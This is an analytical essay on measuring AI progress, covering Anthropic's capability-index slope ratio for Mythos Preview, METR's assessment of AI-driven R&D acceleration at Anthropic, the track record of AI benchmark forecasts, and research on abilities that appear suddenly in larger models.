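Anthropic starts from the AECI, its own version of Epoch's index. In April the calculation covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. For each of its own models, Anthropic keeps the settings that give the highest score, and drops every model that doesn't beat all earlier ones. It then chooses a breakpoint, fits a line on each side and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

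To estimate the error in each score, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much a score depends on particular benchmarks in the company's collection, but not how it would change with a different collection. Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the error bars on its score were large.

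Anthropic also ran a walk-forward check, refitting the index at each past release date with only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The check matters because the method, which Anthropic adapted from Ho and colleagues, is prone to false alarms.

### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later. The Opus 4.7 system card compares both with a trend line through eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. A comment on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the results. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 is about 1.0 point above it, or four weeks of progress, and Anthropic considers this gap within the trend's error bars. Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above it, or five months of progress.

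With eight evenly spaced models, the upper limit of the 95% prediction interval for the next one is 3.1 times the residual scatter above the trend line. Mythos Preview, at 5.8 points above the line, is outside that limit unless the scatter was at least 1.9 points. The scatter around Epoch's public trend is 1.2 points, and Anthropic describes its own earlier trend as steady, so ordinary scatter probably doesn't explain the departure. But the comparison is rough, because AECI and ECI points are different units and the formula assumes that Anthropic measured Mythos Preview as precisely as the older models.

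Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, so it shows only that Anthropic's second-best model was near the old trend line, not that progress had returned to normal. It has no direct effect on the slope ratio, which counts only record-setting models. Neither does Claude Opus 4.8, from May, which also did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic (2026).

After any large jump, this rule hides a return to the old trend for a time. The old trend would have taken about five months to reach Mythos Preview's level. Until then, only new models above the old trend could enter the calculation, and models that had fallen back to it were left out.

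### The choice of breakpoint

Anthropic calculated the ratio with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The results ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3.

| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after it. If the two lines have to meet at the breakpoint, the ratio is then

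slope ratio = 1 + (months ahead of the old trend) / (months since the break)

Mythos Preview was 5.1 months ahead of trend on the Opus 4.7 card's figures and came two months after Opus 4.6, which gives a ratio of 3.6. If Anthropic had announced the model a month later with the same score, it would have been 4.1 months ahead after three months, and the ratio would have been 2.4. Much of the apparent acceleration therefore depends on the release date.

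Moving the break back to Opus 4.5 adds Opus 4.6 to the later group, so the line now spans more than four months. If Opus 4.6 was on the old trend, the same 5.8-point departure gives a ratio of about 1.9, close to the published 1.86. Both ratios describe one unusual model and do not show how fast the models after it will improve. Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not know whether the change in slope would continue.

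Even the old slope is uncertain, at between 15 and 16 points a year in the Mythos Preview card and 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 card. At the steeper slope, 5.8 points equals about four and a half months of progress instead of five.

### Human research or more compute

Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had caused the bend. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's progress, and a slope ratio of 1.86 or more seems close to a doubling. Anthropic concluded for several reasons that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold.

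The most direct was that human researchers had made the advances Anthropic could identify. The people involved said in interviews with Anthropic that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic withheld the details as sensitive research, though it told external reviewers more. It also pointed out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the tools used to build Mythos Preview, so any acceleration caused by the model itself would appear only in its successors.

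Anthropic looked into several internal claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

Another reason came from a survey in which technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a less reassuring estimate, that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast.

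These two estimates are further apart than they look. If progress grows as a fixed power of staff productivity, Anthropic's figures imply a power of about 0.19 and Greenblatt's imply 0.40. On Anthropic's figures, a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress 1.3 times as fast. On Greenblatt's, progress would double in speed if staff became only five or six times as productive.

The main rival explanation for Mythos Preview's score is more training compute. The model belongs to a new tier, larger than the Opus models. Greenblatt guessed that its training took about 10²⁷ operations and that larger or better pretraining accounted for much of the gain. This would explain why Opus 4.7 was near the old trend line only nine days later, since a smaller model would not have had that benefit. However, 10²⁷ operations is roughly on the long-run trend for frontier models' training compute, which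 counts against this explanation.

The two explanations imply different things about the next model. A company can move to a larger model size once and then return to its earlier pace. A new research method might also give a single gain, but it could be the first of several. Without details of the research, outsiders couldn't tell how much of the gain came from each.

### A smaller departure on the public index

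Some sceptics doubted that the departure from the trend was as large as Anthropic's index suggested. Ramez Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale and found a smaller departure. His conversion is not very reliable, since at least one older score on his chart doesn't match Epoch's, but Epoch's own data support the general point. In the half-year to June 2026, Epoch's frontier rose at 15 points a year, hardly faster than its earlier average of 14.

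Anthropic's index relies mostly on benchmarks that the company runs internally. If the company also used those benchmarks to guide training, its models could improve faster on them than on public tests. Even without this effect, one company's progress can speed up as it catches up with or overtakes a rival, while the public frontier, which consists of the best models from any company, continues at the same rate.

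### METR's objections to the February risk report

In its May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had already asked for better evidence about the company's pace. METR accepted the report's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

METR considered the questions in Anthropic's staff survey too coarse and poorly framed, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Another of METR's objections matters more for the trend. Anthropic's report argued mainly that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but METR objected that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which could also be dangerous. A slope ratio is better suited to detecting such a speed-up than a survey about replacing researchers, although it doesn't identify the cause.

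According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied on internal research tests, the staff survey and the company's monitoring for signs of acceleration, none of which Anthropic had published in full.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's next report, in August, gave different impressions. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Given that much uncertainty, "roughly two" would have been more informative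 than "less than two".

### METR's study of November 2026

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had benchmark scores for internal models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and records of the company's spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 people. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

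METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That baseline mostly falls within the faster period that Epoch AI associates with reasoning models, so the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one.

The interval doesn't account for every choice METR could have made in its analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable alternatives gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that the AECI might understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic might tune its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. The ratio of 1.4 is more relevant than 1.9 to a forecaster who wants a bound for the whole frontier.

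After combining these results with other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. This range extends lower than the AECI interval because it covers more kinds of error. For example, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's caution that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a computer or language model can grade, and not to messier work.

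METR listed other reasons why its estimate could be wrong. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI growth had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster than before, so it ruled that out as the cause of the acceleration. This doesn't settle the argument about Mythos Preview, because a company can use more compute for one model than for its smaller models while its total training compute grows at a steady rate.

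METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but was very unsure of this figure. It thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, which is compatible with Anthropic's claim that people were behind the advances in Mythos Preview. The researchers METR interviewed described AI mostly as an assistant rather than something that did research alone.

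If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate. Whether that crosses Anthropic's threshold depends on how strictly one reads both numbers. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

Employees' estimates of their productivity gains had grown much faster than the AECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model thought it made them around 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. With the two powers calculated above, a twelvefold productivity gain would speed up progress 1.6 times on Anthropic's April figures and 2.7 times on Greenblatt's. METR's estimate falls between them, so Anthropic's April calculation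 may have been too conservative, though the polls are too rough to show by how much.

Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking much of this, and METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. METR also said that its team disagreed about the results and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Full publication would have made the study easier to check, but given these disagreements and ambiguities, it might not have settled the question.

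Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its safety policy.

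### What the unreleased models changed

Before METR's study, Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that, according to METR, the study's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The study calls these Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

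The newest models matter most, because a jump and an acceleration look almost the same at first. Suppose Anthropic's models improved by 15 points a year until October 2025. In one case, they kept improving at that rate but also made a single jump of 5.8 points in April 2026. In the other, their rate rose to 29 points a year in October 2025, about the slope of METR's recent trend line, and there was no jump.

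| Points gained since October 2025 | One-off jump | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| By April 2026 | 13.3 | 14.5 |
| By July 2026 | 17.1 | 21.8 |
| By October 2026 | 20.8 | 29.0 |

The difference is only about one point in April, far too small to detect given Mythos Preview's error bars, but it grows to eight points by October. A forecaster who had only the models released by summer could reasonably believe in the jump. The models that Anthropic finished in the autumn gave much stronger evidence for a change in slope. thezvi had been sceptical of the theory that only Mythos Preview was unusual. He accepted that the public models didn't rule it out, but he thought the internal models did.

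In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different groups of models and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the scores quite well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks later raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay favors the explanation that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently. The error bars are large enough that noise could also explain some of the pattern.

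With the Mythos models left out, the later Opus models rise by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line, even though Opus 4.7 had been close to the old trend. dprkay thinks this is partly because the Opus models are catching up with Mythos, since Anthropic could train them on the output of Mythos models. If so, the Opus slope should fall once they have caught up.

Adding internal models could also exaggerate the acceleration. On dprkay's reading of the chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 were each 1.6 to 1.7 points above a public model from the same date. If the earlier part of the series contains only released models, and those also had stronger internal counterparts, then part of the change in slope comes from comparing public models with internal ones. A lead of that size at the end of a year adds about 0.1 to the ratio, which is half the difference between 1.7 and 1.9.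 A fair comparison would use internal models from both periods.

Still, outsiders mainly face the opposite problem, because the models missing from their data are likely to be the strongest. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its cyber capabilities and had no plans to release Model 2. A forecaster who used only public models in October 2026 and treated Mythos Preview as a one-off jump would have expected about 15 points of progress over the next year. At the rate METR found with the internal models, progress would be 29 points. An allowance for residual scatter could not cover that 14-point gap, since even Mythos Preview had been less than six points above the old trend.

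## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Forecasters have been predicting AI benchmark scores for specific dates for several years, and many of those dates have now passed. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned an early set of predictions from professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind. He reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The forecasting site Metaculus put some of the same questions to its users. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute has polled a standing panel of AI experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The table also includes an informal poll of METR's staff.

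| Forecaster | Quantity forecast | Median | Interval | Result | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | full distribution | 50.3% | No, far above |
| Hypermind, August 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | full distribution | 67.5% | No, far above |
| Hypermind, summer 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 64.1% | full distribution | 69.6% | Yes |
| Hypermind, summer 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | full distribution | 86.4% | No, far above |
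| Steinhardt, July 2022 | MATH, June 2023 | 73% | 55–90% (80% interval) | 69.6% | Yes |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | MMLU, June 2023 | 82% | 77–89% (50% interval) | 86.4% | Yes |
| Metaculus, by June 2023 | MATH, June 2023 | 76.3% | 70.7–79.5% (50% interval) | 69.6% | No, just below |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam, end of 2025 | 51.9% | 40.1–62.5% | about 38% | Probably not, below |
| Expert panel, 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | – | at least 33% | Far above the median |
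| METR staff, late 2025 | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | about 22 hours | about 9–52 hours (80% interval) | about 40 hours by November | Yes, so far |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | – | 3.1 hours by May | Not yet due |

Forecasts of AI progress miss for different reasons. Sometimes a trend continues but the forecaster expected less progress than it implied. In other cases the trend breaks without warning, or the forecaster predicts a break that doesn't come. Forecasters who discount a trend that is still holding should give it more weight, while those surprised by a break need wider intervals.

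### A break that forecasters missed

MATH is a set of competition math problems with free-form answers. The best score was 6.9% when Hypermind's forecasters made their first predictions. Many forecasters thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). On 30 June 2022, the day the question closed, Google published a score of 50.3% for Minerva, a language model with extra training on technical writing. The record until then had been about 7%, so the median forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier.

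Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution its forecasters could enter. Steinhardt also paid another group, Samotsvety, for a forecast without that limit, and it underestimated progress too. The score of 50.3%, reached in 2022, was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's distribution for 2026.

Forecasters also had very little data to extrapolate from. MATH was only a few months old, and its creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly with model size. The history of other new benchmarks would have been a better guide. A reader of Steinhardt's post cited LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Minerva's gain came partly from methods that earlier attempts on MATH had not used, such as writing out the reasoning and taking a majority vote over many answers. Steinhardt notes in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* that the vote alone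 added almost 17 points.

Minerva also surprised participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 169 experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) made forecasts in 2022 and tried to persuade one another. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that in the first round the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above the score Minerva had just achieved.

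The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what eventually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

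All four outcomes reflect the same rapid progress in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. Still, the superforecasters' average of 9.7% is low enough to suggest that they misjudged the pace and were not just unlucky. The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so their error on AI wasn't part of a general pessimism about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

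### Trends that forecasters discounted

Hypermind's second MMLU forecast was wrong in a different way, because it fell well below the existing trend. Scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, which would have taken them from 67.5% to about 82% in a year, but the forecasters' median was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given 74.2%. GPT-4 reached 86.4%, so extending the trend would have given a much closer forecast.

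The expert panel's forecast for the 80% time horizon may turn out to be another such case. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, from a baseline of 1.5 hours when the survey ran in April and May. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and members of the public 3 hours. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, the pace METR had measured since 2019. At the faster pace measured since 2023, the horizon would reach five to six hours by the end of 2026.

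In May, METR's highest published estimate of the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time was 3 hours 6 minutes, already most of the way to a forecast for December. If GPT-6 Astra can complete 40-hour tasks 50% of the time, and its 80% horizon is a fifth to a quarter as long, that horizon would now be 8 to 10 hours. The ratio is uncertain because OpenAI's internal data suggest that reliability has improved more slowly on short tasks than on long ones.

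LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, is harder to classify. The panel's median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the panel expected. The benchmark regularly gets new problems, which may be harder, but the 33% will still count for the 2026 question. The forecasters may have discounted an existing trend or failed to foresee a break in it, and the two medians can't show which.

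METR's staff did better. In late 2025, after the measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, ten to twelve of them gave an average probability of 68% that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. A bell curve on a log scale through those two answers has a median of about 22 hours and puts 40 hours at the 81st percentile. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that median corresponds to a doubling about every 134 days, close to the 131 days that METR published in January, although some readers thought a median above 20 hours was well above trend. The result is only roughly comparable, since METR has changed its tasks, and the staff had given a probability of only about 60% that the question would have a clear answer.

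One forecast error could be ordinary scatter, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the forecaster has the slope of the trend wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were both well above expectations, but that this alone was a small reason to change the forecast, since some models should be fairly large jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 then beat expectations too.

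### Accelerations that came late or not at all

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research and setting off a surge in capabilities. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace and later put the figure nearer 75%. At 65%, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16.

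Part of the shortfall arose because the scenario overestimated how much AI was raising productivity in early 2025. METR had not yet published its trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools. The AI Futures Project now thinks the gain in late 2025 was about what it had assumed for the start of the year. Starting from too high an estimate puts actual progress behind the forecast at every later point, even if growth is as fast as predicted.

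At least some of the predicted acceleration did come. In a November 2026 study, METR found an acceleration at Anthropic and attributed much of it to AI. The scenario's main error may have been its timing.

Its lead author has since revised his dates in both directions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group shortened its timelines slightly again in its August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

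Metaculus users moved their median date for "weakly general AI" later, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. Part of such a move can happen without any bad news about the pace of progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening each year, which makes the median wait about 3.1 years. If a year passes without the event and the forecaster keeps the same estimate, the median wait is still about 3.1 years, so the predicted date is a year later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that over a longer period, Metaculus estimates for both weaker and stronger versions of general AI fell from about 50 years away to about five. Neither revision shows whether the forecasts were accurate, because the event hasn't happened yet.

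One jump in AI capability can lead people to expect another, as happened with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Within a month of the benchmark's release, OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Before o3, the typical forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual result of 40.7%, and afterwards it was about 10% above, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Epoch's writer had expected a score clearly above 50% and thought 75% was not unreasonable. The median on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, which also lists related questions, was 43.4%.

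Metaculus users probably also overestimated progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. Their median forecast for the best score before 2026 was 51.9%. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) gives the best score on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard on 2 February 2026 as 38.3%, just below the Metaculus range. Metaculus and the dashboard may count results differently, so this miss is less certain than the others. Forecasts of a slowdown have failed too, including the sigmoid fitted to METR's data.

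### Were the intervals too narrow?

The most complete record comes from a survey that the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, ran for 2025. Its 421 participants were mostly early in their careers, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Many also gave 80% intervals, so it is possible to check how often the actual results fell inside them. The starting scores below include o3.

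| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

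Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 684 intervals contained the result, almost exactly the share expected for 80% intervals. Epoch raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after first publishing, so the share for that benchmark may be based on the lower score. Four of the five results were above the median forecast. If the benchmarks were independent, at least four of five results would land above unbiased medians nearly 19% of the time.

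This suggests that people judged their own uncertainty well, but it is weaker evidence than 684 intervals would normally provide, because everyone was forecasting the same five outcomes. An unexpected breakthrough in 2025 could have made most of the intervals miss at once, as Minerva did with forecasts in 2022.

Although the participants were about right on average, their misses on individual benchmarks were larger than they look in percentage points. On the logistic scale that underlies the ECI, progress on Cybench was 1.9 times the median forecast, while progress on SWE-bench Verified, measured from o3's score, was half the median forecast. The SWE-bench miss was only seven points because the same amount of progress adds fewer points near the top of the scale. Some forecasters had also worked from an outdated SWE-bench starting score of 55%, and faulty problems in the benchmark may have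 held the result down.

Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the Cybench error. Some participants didn't extrapolate the earlier scores at all, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

Forecast intervals were least reliable for revenue, where only 58% contained the actual result. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, against a median forecast of $16 billion. The survey gave participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of $6.4 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

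Earlier forecast intervals were often too narrow at the top. In 2022, Steinhardt and the AI experts in the persuasion tournament had almost the same median forecast for the top MATH score in 2024, 80.7% and 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. Each was meant to have a 5% chance of being exceeded. A year later, Steinhardt compared both with the updated Metaculus forecast, which gave a 7% chance of exceeding his 95th percentile and about a 15% chance of exceeding theirs. This suggests that a few points near the maximum score can matter a lot, although the comparison is with a better-informed forecast rather than the final result.

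A single expert's interval also leaves out disagreement between experts. Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty and disagreement between experts each account for roughly half of the variation in their panel's forecasts. If "variation" here means variance, an interval that reflects both should be about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's.

### Extrapolation and judgement

All the forecasters in the first table could weigh a trend however they liked, so their misses are weak evidence about how well extrapolation alone would have worked. METR's six-month bound, which is not in the table, was purely an extrapolation, and the OpenAI models that were measured stayed below it.

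Steinhardt's forecasts from July 2022 allow a more direct comparison because he wrote down his reasoning. From March 2021 to June 2022, the MATH record had risen by about 2.9 points a month. Extending that trend another year gave 85.1%. He expected progress to slow to about 60% of that rate, as it often had on other benchmarks after an early jump, and this gave 71%. After weighing other evidence and the Metaculus forecast, he settled on 73%. The result was 69.6%, so his judgement removed most of the error in the simple extrapolation.

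The extrapolation failed because nearly all of the 43-point gain came from Minerva. Dividing a single jump by the months before it gives a monthly rate at which scores never rose. Extrapolation did better on MMLU, where progress had been steadier. Steinhardt calculated that the score would reach 89% if progress did not slow, but chose a median forecast of 82%. The result was 86.4%, slightly closer to the extrapolation.

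The rules about which results count can affect a forecast's accuracy as much as the forecasting method. The paper behind the 69.6% also described a better way of choosing among a model's answers, which added about 10 points, but Steinhardt excluded it because the training had used data that the rules didn't allow. With looser rules, the result would have been about 80%, and the Metaculus median of 76.3% would have been too low instead of too high.

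Across all 38 questions resolved so far in the persuasion tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The rules might not do as well on AI benchmarks alone.

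### Early results favour surprises

People remember forecasts that failed badly, such as the often-cited 12.7% for MATH. In the same contest, progress on Something Something v2, a video benchmark, was only somewhat faster than predicted, and progress on a version of the CIFAR-10 image test with pictures altered to fool the model was somewhat slower. An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions found weak, inconclusive signs that users expected more progress than occurred.

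The order in which questions are settled adds to this bias. When forecasters predict the date of an event, an early arrival settles the question early, so any question settled before its median date is one where progress was faster than the median forecast. ForecastBench, which compares the forecasting accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters, may be an example. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median dates for AI to beat superforecasters of 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported probable parity in 2026. Forecasts for 2028 that were too optimistic cannot be shown to be wrong until 2028 has passed.

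Questions about the best score by a given date have the same problem. Because a record can only rise, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong early, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the date has passed. The LiveCodeBench forecast for 2026 was already too low before the year began.

In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Ajeya Cotra checked ten predictions about what AI would not do that year. By 13 August one seemed to have failed, the prediction that no model would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished *Pokémon Red* in May, and a Fable model had finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June. The other nine could still fail, and none could be confirmed before the end of December.

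So far, 38 of the persuasion tournament's 172 questions have resolved, and the next group isn't due until 2030. The AI Digest's benchmark questions are less affected by this bias because they all closed at the end of 2025, regardless of the scores. The 81% coverage on those questions is therefore better evidence about typical forecasts than the collection of famous misses, though it comes from only one year and five benchmarks.

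## Experiments on abilities that appear suddenly

When a released model beats a forecast, outsiders rarely know what its developer changed, so they can't tell whether the improvement came from the same process as earlier ones. With small models, researchers can train a series by the same method, change only the size or the amount of data, and see whether scores rise evenly. On some tasks, scores stay near zero, or no better than guessing, as the models get larger, and then rise steeply.

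### Abilities missing from small models

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of examples of abilities that appear suddenly in larger models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

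The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later did clearly better than guessing, with about eight times the training compute and without the major changes they had proposed. A forecaster who expected the flat results to continue would have been wrong.

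Wei and colleagues thought these thresholds could change. Better training data can lower them. Following instructions first seemed to require about 100 billion parameters, but researchers soon got small models of a different design to do it. Wei and colleagues also warned that giving credit only for exact answers can hide gradual improvement.

### A ten-step task

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned that warning into a general explanation. If a task has L steps, the model has the same chance p of getting each one right, and the steps are independent, then

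chance of completing the task = p^L

Suppose a task has ten steps, and the chance of getting each one right rises by 15 percentage points with every new model. In the experiments, the steps were tokens, the word fragments or digits that a language model produces one at a time.

| One step right | All ten right | Gain on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | – |
| 65% | 1.3% | 1.2 points |
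| 80% | 10.7% | 9.4 points |
| 95% | 59.9% | 49.1 points |

The last improvement, from 80% to 95% accuracy per step, raises success on the whole task from about 11% to 60%. Someone who had seen only the earlier gains of 1.2 and 9.4 points would probably not have expected a gain of 49 points, even though accuracy per step rose by equal amounts.

Converting the whole-task scores to log-odds, the scale behind the ECI, makes the three gains nearly equal, at 2.6, 2.2 and 2.5. But this requires measuring very low scores accurately. On a test of 100 such tasks, the first model would score zero 91% of the time, and the second about a quarter of the time.

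Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the apparent jumps became smooth improvements. Accuracy also rose smoothly when they used many more test problems, and even the smallest model did better than chance.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under exact match or multiple choice scoring, neither of which gives partial credit. That share would mean less if most tasks used those two scores anyway, though BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways. With so many tasks, scores and model families, some combinations would also appear to show sudden jumps by chance.

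### What partial credit leaves unexplained

Partial credit explains why a score jumped, but a user may need the whole task done. If an agent has to complete ten stages of a cyberattack, the danger rises with its chance of completing all ten, so the jump from 11% to 60% is a real increase in risk.

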